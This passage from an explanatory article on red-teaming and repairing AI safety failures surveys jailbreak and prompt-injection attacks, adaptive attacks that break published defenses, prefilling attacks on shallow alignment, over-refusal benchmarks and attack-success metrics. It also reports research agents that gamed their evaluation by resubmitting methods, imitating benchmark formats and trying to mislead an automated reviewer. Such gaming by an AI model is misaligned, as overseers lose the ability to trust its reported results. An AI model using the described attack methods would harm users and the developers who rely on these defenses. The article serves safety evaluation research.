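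MAGIC worked far better than A3 on Qwen but hardly at all on DeepSeek, where A3 did fairly well. This supports choosing a method for each model, as ReSI did. It used A3-style fine-tuning in all three of DeepSeek's rounds, and critique training followed by reinforcement learning in both of Qwen's. But comparing ReSI with MAGIC and A3 doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing, because ReSI could also draw on several sources of attacks.

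The gate protected performance only on the tests it included. Ministral's score fell on two tests outside the gate, by about five points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and by more than three on MMLU-Pro.

### Repairs chosen on a small test

When an agent tries many repairs and keeps the one that scores best on a validation test, that score tends to overstate how well the repair works. ReSI mostly guards against this. Its attacks start from WildJailbreak's training requests, it selects repairs using 128 other requests, and its final test uses 2,000 from a separate set. HarmBench and X-Teaming are not used in training or selection.

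The exception is H-CoT, a set of attacks that hijack a model's safety reasoning. When a target already resisted at least 95% of WildJailbreak's attacks, ReSI chose between candidates by their results on 50 H-CoT requests. The final H-CoT test also has 50 requests, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets overlap. In a recorded Qwen run, ReSI kept a version that failed on 4% of these requests over a later one that failed on 8%, a difference of two requests. The final table also reports 4% for Qwen. ReSI reused parts of the tests for over-refusal and instruction following in the same way, so X-Teaming provides better evidence of progress on unfamiliar attacks.

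Small validation sets also make the gate unreliable. ReSI's default check for over-refusal uses 50 harmless requests, each worth two percentage points. With a limit of three points, a model can answer one fewer request than the original and still pass, but not two.

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave an agent more freedom. GPT-6.1 Sol had 12 hours to repair a version of Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had been removed, and it could test its attempts on 338 questions as often as it liked. The researchers kept another 337 questions for a single final test and ruled out any repair that raised refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points.

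A grader judged each answer in the final test three times. Judgments of harmful help fell from 470 out of 663 to 1, compared with 26 for the official version of Gemma. But judgments of wrongful refusal rose from 0 to 25 out of 348, or 7.2%, which exceeded the limit. The chosen repair had stayed within that limit on the questions the agent could see, but the final test used questions hidden from the agent.

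Luck alone could produce a result like this. Suppose a repaired model really refuses 7% of harmless requests and the limit is 5%. It would still pass a test of 116 harmless questions, the number in the final test, about one time in six. If an agent tried ten such models and their results were independent, at least one would pass about 85% of the time. Skye and Eam's final test at least exposed the problem, but it drew on the same two public benchmarks as the practice questions, so it couldn't show how the repaired model would handle a different kind of request.

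## Whether the repair holds against new attacks

Retests of a repaired model differ mainly in how far they depart from the training data. The easiest retests reuse the training prompts, and the hardest give an attacker time to look for new attacks on the repaired model.

### A ladder of retests

The examples in this table are for the model that agreed with a user who insisted that 17 times 6 is 112.

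| Retest | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts | The user makes the same claim in the same words | Training changed the response to this input |
| Reworded prompts | The user makes the same claim in other words | The repair doesn't depend on exact wording |
| New prompts of the same kind | The user gets a different sum wrong | The model handles this kind of failure, at least as the test generator produces it |
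| Withheld kinds | The user disputes a historical date, although training covered only sums | Some of what the model learned carries over to unfamiliar cases |
| Adaptive attacker | A tester tries one argument after another and builds on whatever works | An attacker with this skill and budget has trouble breaking the repair |
| Ordinary use | Students do their homework with the model | The failure is rare in practice, and the model still accepts valid corrections |

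The early steps take little effort and are worth running, because a model that still fails on its own training prompts hasn't been repaired. But passing them is weak evidence that the model will pass the later steps.

Few ordinary users are determined attackers, so a model can do well in normal traffic and still have a serious weakness that an adaptive attack could expose. Results from simulated tests and real use can also differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document from August, reports that 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy in simulated conversations about self-harm that were designed to be difficult, down from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

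*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared models' scores on established safety tests with their scores on newly generated harmful prompts, about half of which were reworded variants with the same harmful intent. GPT-4o fell from 97.3% to 68.0% and Gemini 3 from 93.1% to 55.5%, while Claude 3.5 scored 99.3% on both. The drops probably exaggerate the effect of new prompts, because the older average includes tests that measure something other than refusal, and the researchers selected new prompts that were difficult and that separated models well. Still, a high score on public prompts, which may have entered the training data, was a poor guide to how several of these models handled new ones.

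### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) measured how well a repair holds against unfamiliar attacks compared with familiar ones. Their attacker writes harmful requests from the viewpoint of invented people, such as engineers and pharmacists, instead of rewriting a list of seed requests. A trained scorer then predicts how many of six small models each request will succeed against. The Medium set contains the 6,342 requests predicted to succeed against five models, and the Hard set contains the 820 predicted to succeed against all six.

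The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of those six models, on 2,000 Medium prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. They added 7,000 general instructions to keep the model from becoming too cautious. The table gives the share of prompts that drew a response judged harmful.

| Test | Source of the prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard | The same attacker as the training data | 70.37% | 0.37% |
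| ReNeLLM | A different automated attack | 44.55% | 19.35% |
| CodeChameleon | A different automated attack | 2.56% | 3.66% |
| BeaverTails | A public red-teaming dataset | 1.57% | 0.14% |

On AutoRed-Hard, the familiar test, failures fell from about 577 prompts to 3, a result that on its own would suggest the problem was almost solved. On ReNeLLM, failures fell by more than half, so part of the repair carried over, but nearly one prompt in five still worked. The model already resisted the other two sets before training, so they could show little improvement.

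The repaired model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, fell from 7.2 to 7.0. Diao and colleagues don't report an over-refusal test. This omission matters because their prompts resemble ordinary professional questions. When they asked Llama 3 70B whether the Hard prompts might lead to unsafe answers, it flagged only 16%. A model trained to refuse such prompts may also refuse legitimate questions from engineers and pharmacists.

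### Attackers that adapt to the repair

The ReNeLLM prompts were unfamiliar to the repaired model, but nobody had written them to defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks to defeat 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses.

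The researchers used automated searches that revise an attack based on its results, and they also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The success rates below are the shares of test cases in which an automated attack succeeded, with many revisions allowed.

| Kind of defense | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for two, 98% for the third |
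| Training on attacks | 3 | 96%, 100%, and every case tested |
| Separate detectors | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't meant to know about | 2 | 95%, and every case tested |

Three of the defenses have results for both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools. The fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defenses that add instructions to the prompt, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three.

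MetaSecAlign's result is the most relevant to red-team repairs, and the other two trained defenses did no better. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize. They note that in earlier work on image classifiers, the only training that produced meaningful robustness kept generating new attacks against the current model, and it worked only for the kinds of attack it generated. This favors self-play over training on a one-time dataset. The limit to generated kinds of attack would also help explain why AdvGame is weak against optimized gibberish.

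People still found attacks that the automated methods missed. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants succeeded in all of them. The human figure pools the efforts of many people, so a typical participant did not necessarily beat the search.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defense could be broken and deliberately ignored how much effort that would take. They concede that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, but they do show that a near-zero failure rate on old attacks isn't evidence of security. Even a failed adaptive attack doesn't prove a defense is secure, because a better attacker may succeed.

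Developers' retests show a similar gap between known and adaptive attacks. In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 1.000 on known prompt injections hidden in connected services. GPT-5.5 Instant had already reached 1.000 at launch, so this test can no longer detect an improvement. For jailbreaks that adapt over a conversation, OpenAI said only that the model performed comparably to its recent predecessors, and called the results "directional rather than definitive". These scores vary more because each scenario includes many attempts, and both the model and the grader have to be right every time. GPT-5.6's uneven results on GPT-Red's withheld attacks are another reason not to infer much from the perfect score.

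### When training changes only the first few words

One possible reason repairs are so narrow is that safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

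P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given that token)

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of producing the first token of a harmful answer and, once it has, an 80% chance of completing the answer. It then gives the harmful answer 72% of the time. Training can cut this to 0.08% by lowering only the first probability, to 0.1%. The model then looks safe in normal tests, but if anything leads it to produce that first token, it still has an 80% chance of completing the answer.

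Qi and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that real models work somewhat like this. The chat version of Llama 2 7B opened with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started the base model's answers with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could therefore already continue a refusal, and safety training only had to get it to start one.

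The researchers also compared the chat and base models' predictions token by token on the same harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. In another test, the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer. The chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% of the time when given 40.

The usual training methods make this shortcut easy to learn. People writing example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation, so it receives no penalty for what it would have written. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), a later theoretical paper, similarly argues that because a base model tends to continue whatever it has begun, training can change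 the first few tokens and let that tendency determine the rest.

If shallow training is a cause of the weakness, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training samples, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. They also included ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers. The table gives the share of test cases in which each attack drew a harmful answer.

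| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized gibberish added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for random word choice | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The attacks in the first two rows closely match the training data, so the large gains are unsurprising. The other two attacks didn't appear in training, so the drop in their success rates is better evidence that shallowness was part of the problem. The gibberish attack still worked in almost a fifth of cases, so shallowness wasn't the only problem. The model's win rate on a chat test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

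Later work supports parts of this account. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports switching off the components that two older models relied on most for reasoning. The models then reasoned much worse, but their internal signals still separated safe requests from unsafe ones. The paper concludes that safety training is superficial, but the result may mean only that many harmful requests are easy to recognize without much reasoning.

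Models that reason before answering may have a different weak point. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier research on poorly aligned reasoning models, many of which leaned strongly towards refusing for most of their reasoning but lost that tendency just before answering. *ShallowDefend* (2026) applies training to the reasoning stage, teaching a model to assess a request and record a decision before responding. The effect of this training was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens.

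The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds the evidence consistent with shallow alignment in the models tested, but insufficient to show that post-training changes only style. The shallow-alignment account also applies most naturally to refusals. To resist a hidden prompt injection, a model has to ignore the injected instruction and finish its assigned task, which it can't do just by opening with a stock phrase.

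### Fewer failures, more refusals

A repair can pass every adversarial test on the ladder by making the model refuse too much. An invented test set has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look similar. Repair A makes the model refuse three quarters of the requests it used to answer, harmful or not, while Repair B increases refusals only for the harmful ones.

| | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
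|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 4 | 76 | 4 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 156 | 114 | 186 |

Both repairs cut the failure rate on harmful requests from 40% to 10%, so they would score the same on an attack test. But repair A taught the model nothing about harm and made it wrong more often overall. To prevent this kind of result, WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A retest needs similar prompts to detect the problem.

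*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced the safe prompts that several of the studies above used to measure over-refusal. There are 25 questions of each of ten types, and they use words or topics that also occur in dangerous requests. Examples include questions about buying a can of coke, killing weeds and building a weapon in Minecraft. The set also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, which often differ from a safe prompt by only a word or two, such as killing a person instead of a Python process. The unsafe prompts matter because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions.

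With its original system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, the model fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. A Mistral model refused almost no questions, safe or unsafe. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe questions, partly refusing 2%, and answering only one unsafe question. Röttger and colleagues attribute the wrongful refusals to models reacting to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole question.

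XSTest's questions are single English sentences, and most are easy for current models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran prompts from ten public test sets on six production models and found the classic over-refusal sets nearly saturated. Jordan also counts the model's own refusals separately from blocks by the provider's classifiers. Developers need to do the same, because retraining the model won't change what a separate classifier blocks.

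Deniz and colleagues generate new borderline questions from Wikipedia material instead of reusing a fixed list. The table shows their over-refusal results beside their results on newly generated harmful prompts. All these models now have successors.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.1% | 83.9% |
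| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |

Models that were safer on one test generally refused more on the other. Deniz and colleagues conclude that current training can't separate the two kinds of request. That seems too strong, because GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 scored above 90% on both. Still, ranking the models by either column alone would be misleading, since Gemini 3 is last in one and first in the other.

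Specialist fields need their own prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, some of which concern work that could be misused. It adds 15 prompts with no defensive or medical purpose, which a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Without these 15, a low refusal rate could mean either that a model judges requests well or that it isn't cautious at all.

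Some researchers combine both kinds of error in one number. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses an F1 score, which rises when a model refuses more harmful requests and falls when it refuses more harmless ones. In the invented example, F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.68 after repair A and rises to 0.93 after repair B. The score depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless test prompts, so developers should also report the two error rates.

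### Repairs found by automated researchers

The study by Chen and colleagues gives more hopeful evidence that repairs can carry over to new tests. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised repairs for ten kinds of failure, working on one kind at a time. These included attacks such as prompt injection, as well as failures that need no attacker, such as hallucination, social bias and hiding uncertainty. Teams of five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and each team had up to 48 hours.

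The agents could not copy good answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data. They tried to improve three to five benchmarks per failure, and the score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training had closed:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

An improvement from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The jailbreak benchmarks used three kinds of disguise, so a repair that worked against only one kind would score zero.

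The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 67% for jailbreaks, 79% for prompt injection, and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Each figure is the best of many attempts, often more than 150, so luck probably inflates it a little.

The further tests are more informative:

- **Held-out benchmarks.** The agents never saw these. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model here. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.
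- **Multi-turn audits.** Petri, an auditing tool that simulates adversarial conversations, ran for one, three and five turns. The repaired models did better on almost every failure at each length.
- **Larger models.** The methods still worked when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers used the held-out benchmarks to choose which leading method to audit and try on larger models. They didn't use Petri for any such choice in these experiments, so it is the less biased test. But neither test reaches the adaptive step of the ladder as Nasr and colleagues define it, because no attacker devoted extensive resources to learning to defeat a particular repair.

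For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could test and revise their methods.

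In a separate early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was trying to improve the model's Petri score, Petri was no longer an independent test. Solutions that increased over-refusal were rejected in this experiment, whereas the checks listed for the small models cover only knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

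A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and some tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the cheating attempts produced a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

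The researchers also note that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for what a model does in deployment, and that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They add that the agents can work only on failures that have a benchmark, which excludes failures too new or too rare for anyone to have built one.

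## What attack success rates and coverage scores count

If a developer reports a 5% attack success rate on a repaired model, it could mean that one attempt in 20 worked, or that testers reached one goal in 20 after hundreds of attempts at each. The model is much more robust in the second case. Neither rate measures how many kinds of attack the testers used, so some reports add a coverage or diversity score, which can also mean several things.

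### One attempt or many

The success rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. The success rate within k attempts is the share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of reaching it within k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500. GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 0.05% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need about 2,000 independent attempts for the same 63% chance.

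The formula applies to one goal at a time, and using an average success rate over many goals can give the wrong result. Suppose attacks on 100 goals succeed in 10% of attempts overall. If every goal has a 10% chance per attempt, 20 attempts at each will succeed at least once on about 88 of them. If ten goals always succeed and the other 90 never do, 20 attempts at each will still succeed on only ten.

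Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured this spread in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against a simulated application that also used GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while a smaller group succeeded fairly often, so judging an attack by a single try can easily put it in the wrong group. The attacker improved more when the researchers revised its instructions using results from repeated trials rather than single tries.

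Attempts also differ in how much computing time they take. *AutoPI* compares prompt-injection attackers on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. One attempt by PIMiner, an attacker that draws on a library of strategies, took about 14 seconds of processor time, while one by AutoPI took 0.6 seconds. With equal computing power, PIMiner could make about 32 attempts per scenario and AutoPI more than 500.

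The choice of k can reverse a ranking. On the first attempt, PIMiner succeeded in 31.9% of the scenarios and AutoPI's opening attack in 10.4%. But with equal compute budgets, PIMiner reached 57.3% and one version of AutoPI reached 68.2%. The highest possible rate may be below 100%, because the target sometimes can't complete the injected task even when a user asks for it directly.

### When two success rates can be compared

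*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it had.

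They found a similar mistake in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. Against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the paper reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that varies the settings controlling how randomly the model chooses words, and 31% for one that adds optimized gibberish to the request. For the first attack, Huang's team collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. For the second, they collected only one response to each request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 has a 98% chance of including at least one harmful response, so the two figures can't show which attack is better.

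Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings mattered. They ran 100 requests on two Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 responses to each request under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose much more as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

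Their second example is a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, which allowed each jailbreak about 50 tries but sent the plain requests, with no jailbreak, only once. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of the requests, while 31% of the plain requests succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, with the model set to give very random replies, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't exactly comparable. But most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%, so repetition may well have beaten them. Anyone proposing a new jailbreak should show that it does better than repeating the plain request the same number of times.

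The success rate also depends on whether the attacker must use the same attack for every goal. Suppose five attack templates each work on a different fifth of the goals. The best single template succeeds on 20% of goals, but an attacker who can try all five on each goal succeeds on 100%. Papers have used the name "Top-1" for both figures. A rate is also likely to be higher if researchers tested the attack on the same goals they used to develop it.

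The second condition, accurate measurement, fails if the requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues' test included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the test's ten requests about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The success rate above 80% that Chu and colleagues reported for this category is therefore poor evidence of unsafe behavior. Comparing rates between categories is also risky, because one category may have easier requests. The comparison makes more sense if the requests in each category are a sample of what real users ask.

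Judge errors can also distort a comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. In one of the paper's examples, two models both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The same can happen in a retest after a repair, because a model that has learned a new style of refusal may cause the judge to make different errors. A fair comparison requires the same goals, number of attempts, settings and judge in both tests, but keeping these the same doesn't guarantee one.

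Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples. One confirmed example is enough to show that a failure exists, and people can act on it without a rate.

### A high success rate or many techniques

Suppose attacker A succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, always with the same technique. Attacker B succeeds in 30 of 100, using twelve techniques.

If real attackers could find A's technique, A is more useful for measuring risk, because an attacker who knows the technique will succeed nine times in ten. B's 30% would badly understate that danger. But A's result doesn't show what would happen if the developer blocked the technique.

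B is more useful for choosing training data. If eight of its successes used A's technique and each of the other eleven techniques accounted for two, training on A's 90 findings might block A's technique completely and still leave B able to succeed 22 times. Two examples of a technique are probably too few to learn from, so developers would want to generate more examples of those eleven before training.

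Neither attacker measures how often the model fails in ordinary use. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, diversity when choosing data for safety training, and resemblance to real users' prompts when estimating how often a product will fail. They argue that when computing power is fixed, improving one often makes another worse.

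*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested a less extreme version of A and B. Its system for finding prompt injections has two language-model components that propose tests. One explores untested possibilities, and the other repeats and extends attacks that look promising. The paper counts a vulnerability as unique if no other successful test had the same combination of consequence, injection method and location for the injected text.

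| Components used | Successful tests | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Extending promising attacks only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The explorer's success rate was only 5.5 percentage points lower, and it found more than three times as many vulnerabilities. Combining the components improved both the success rate and the number of vulnerabilities found, so a developer doesn't always have to choose between them.

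The two measures can also rank defenses differently. The defense PI-Guard lowered the success rate of He and colleagues' full system from 52.4% to 42.0%, while another, MELON, lowered it only to 51.0%. Yet MELON removed 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities and PI-Guard removed 12.5%. *AutoPI* also reports that neither defense reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

There is some evidence that narrow training data does harm. The AutoPI paper cites an experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which researchers trained a model with additional attacks that clustered on two templates. The success rate of a family of attacks the model hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

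### What was tried and what succeeded

A coverage score can count the techniques that testers tried or the techniques that worked. The first depends only on the tests, while the second also depends on the target and falls as the target improves. Here is an invented example with a list of 40 techniques:

| Target and test | Techniques tried | Techniques that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Weak target, thorough test | 40 | 30 |
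| Strong target, thorough test | 40 | 4 |
| Weak target, narrow test | 5 | 4 |

The last two rows both have 10% coverage of successes, but in one the model is fairly safe, and in the other the testers tried very little. A reader can tell them apart only if the report also gives the number tried.

AutoPI's results include a real drop of this kind. Its attacker works through a catalogue of 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques. Its successful attacks used 31 of the techniques against Qwen3.6-35B but only nine against Claude Haiku 5.5. The Haiku test was smaller, with 97 scenarios instead of 946, and used a stricter rule for labeling techniques. But the main reason for the drop is that the attacker succeeded in only six scenarios, too few to show many techniques. Most of the techniques worked on Qwen, so the low figure for Haiku probably reflects a robust model more than a weak test.

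Hu and colleagues acknowledge that higher coverage can mean either a better attacker or a less safe model. To separate the two, testers can run different attackers on the same target, or the same attacker with the same budget on different targets.

Even the number of techniques tried is easy to get wrong, because a language model told to use one technique may use another. Of 132 successful attacks checked from AutoPI's first pass through the catalogue, only 73% contained the sub-technique the attacker had been given. AutoPI therefore labels each attack from its text. Labeling by outcome would cause other errors. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which examines collections of prompt-injection tests, notes that some attacks designed to leave the user's task intact disrupt it anyway. A count based on outcomes would group these with attacks designed to disrupt the task.

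ASPIRE produces a map that separates confirmed vulnerabilities from partial successes, failures and untested combinations. When an attack fails, He and colleagues record where it stalled rather than treating the failure as proof of security. For example, the agent may have read the planted text but never called the tool the attacker wanted. This map is more informative than a percentage, especially if it also gives the number of attempts in each cell. A cell that withstood 500 attempts is much better evidence of safety than one that withstood a single attempt.

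### Counting the cells of a taxonomy

The simplest coverage score is:

coverage = cells reached / all cells

A coverage score is mainly useful for finding gaps, because testers can see which cells are empty and aim new tests at them. It is less useful for measuring thoroughness, because one successful attack in a cell counts as much as a hundred.

Hu and colleagues guard against flukes with a high threshold. They pair 14 harm policies with eight languages, making 112 cells. A cell counts only if more than 1,000 of 10,000 generated prompts succeed and differ enough in wording. But a cell with 900 such prompts scores zero, the same as a cell with none.

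The result also depends on how the cells were drawn. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of what language-model attack benchmarks cover, calculates coverage both as the share of cells covered and as the share of taxonomy entries in covered cells. The second method gives about 80%, largely because one heavily studied category, bypassing safety training, holds 74% of the entries. The paper favors counting cells because this gives neglected kinds of attack more weight.

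It also states that splitting rows or columns can only lower the percentage. Splitting usually does lower it, but it can also raise it, even when nobody runs another test. If tests reach five of ten cells, dividing an empty cell in two lowers coverage from 50% to 45%. Dividing a tested cell instead raises coverage to six of eleven, or 55%, if both halves contain tests.

Counting cells also ignores how the successes are distributed among them. He and colleagues therefore use a measure of evenness, normalized entropy:

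evenness = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln K

Here p_i is the share of findings in category i, and K is the number of categories. The score is 0 if all findings are in one category and 1 if every category has the same number. On a list of twelve techniques, the invented attacker A scores 0. Attacker B, which used one technique eight times and the other eleven twice each, scores 0.94. They also report the Simpson index, 1 − Σ p_i², which is the chance that two randomly chosen findings belong to different categories, and B scores 0.88 on it. This index is less sensitive to rare categories, so it mainly shows whether a few common categories dominate.

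Evenness can show that a search was narrow even when it produced many findings. When ASPIRE used Gemini 3.7 Flash to design its attacks, evenness across consequences was 0.90. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it was 0.59, although evenness across injection methods was nearly the same. The smaller model disguised its attacks in as many ways but caused a narrower range of harm. Evenness doesn't measure volume, however, so an attacker with only one finding in each of twelve categories scores a perfect 1.

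### Combinations of factors

Each test combines several features, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten harms, ten attack styles, ten languages and five formats make 10 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 5,000 combinations. Testing each one with a single prompt would still miss many failures that occur only some of the time.

Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. There are 450 pairs here, such as fraud with role play, or role play with Swahili. Each test includes six of them, and a well-chosen set of 100 tests can include them all.

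| What the 100 tests include | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of values | 450 | 450 | 100% |
| Combinations of three values | 400 | 2,500 | 16% |
| Full combinations of all four | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |

This works well for failures that depend on one or two factors. If a model fails on role play in Swahili, whatever the harm or format, at least one test could expose the failure. But if it fails only on fraud requests written as role play in Swahili, the 100 tests will probably miss the failure, because they include only a tenth of the combinations of harm, style and language. If the failure also requires a particular format, the chance that the tests include it is one in 50.

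A report that lists each factor separately can hide untested combinations. Testing ten harms in English and one of them in all ten languages would cover every harm and every language but leave 81 of the 100 harm-language pairs untested. *The Devil is in the Context* finds a similar problem in existing prompt-injection benchmarks, which together cover most individual properties of an attack but leave many combinations of the less common properties untested. The number of tests is also a poor measure of coverage, because a large benchmark can repeat a few designs while a smaller one covers more.

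Attackers can also combine techniques. The 132 sub-techniques in AutoPI's catalogue can form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three. In an earlier collection of prompt injections, the typical template combined three techniques. AutoPI targets one sub-technique at a time, so even a complete pass through its catalogue leaves most combinations untried.

### Measuring differences in wording and meaning

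Some scores compare the attacks with each other. They don't need a taxonomy, but they can't show which categories are missing.

The oldest kind measures word overlap. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, measures how much of one text's wording also appears in others. Self-BLEU applies it to each prompt in a set, using the rest of the set for comparison, and averages the results. The diversity score is then:

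diversity = 1 − self-BLEU

This measure takes little compute and is good at catching an attacker that keeps reusing a template. But rewording a prompt raises the score even if the meaning barely changes. In the version that compares single words, "Tell me a joke about cats" and "Tell me a joke about dogs" share five of six words and score 0.17. "Tell me a joke about cats" and "Know any funny stories involving kittens?" share no words and score 1, although they mean nearly the same thing.

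The word diversity score can also fall because prompts share a setting. Deng and colleagues added different personas to an automated attacker. A historical revisionist produced the highest success rate, averaging 25.7% compared with 15.3% without a persona, while word diversity fell slightly, from 0.592 to 0.580. They attribute the drop to wording that all the prompts took from the persona, so it doesn't show that the attacks exposed fewer kinds of failure.

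To compare meaning, researchers turn each prompt into an embedding and calculate the average distance between pairs:

average distance = mean of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs

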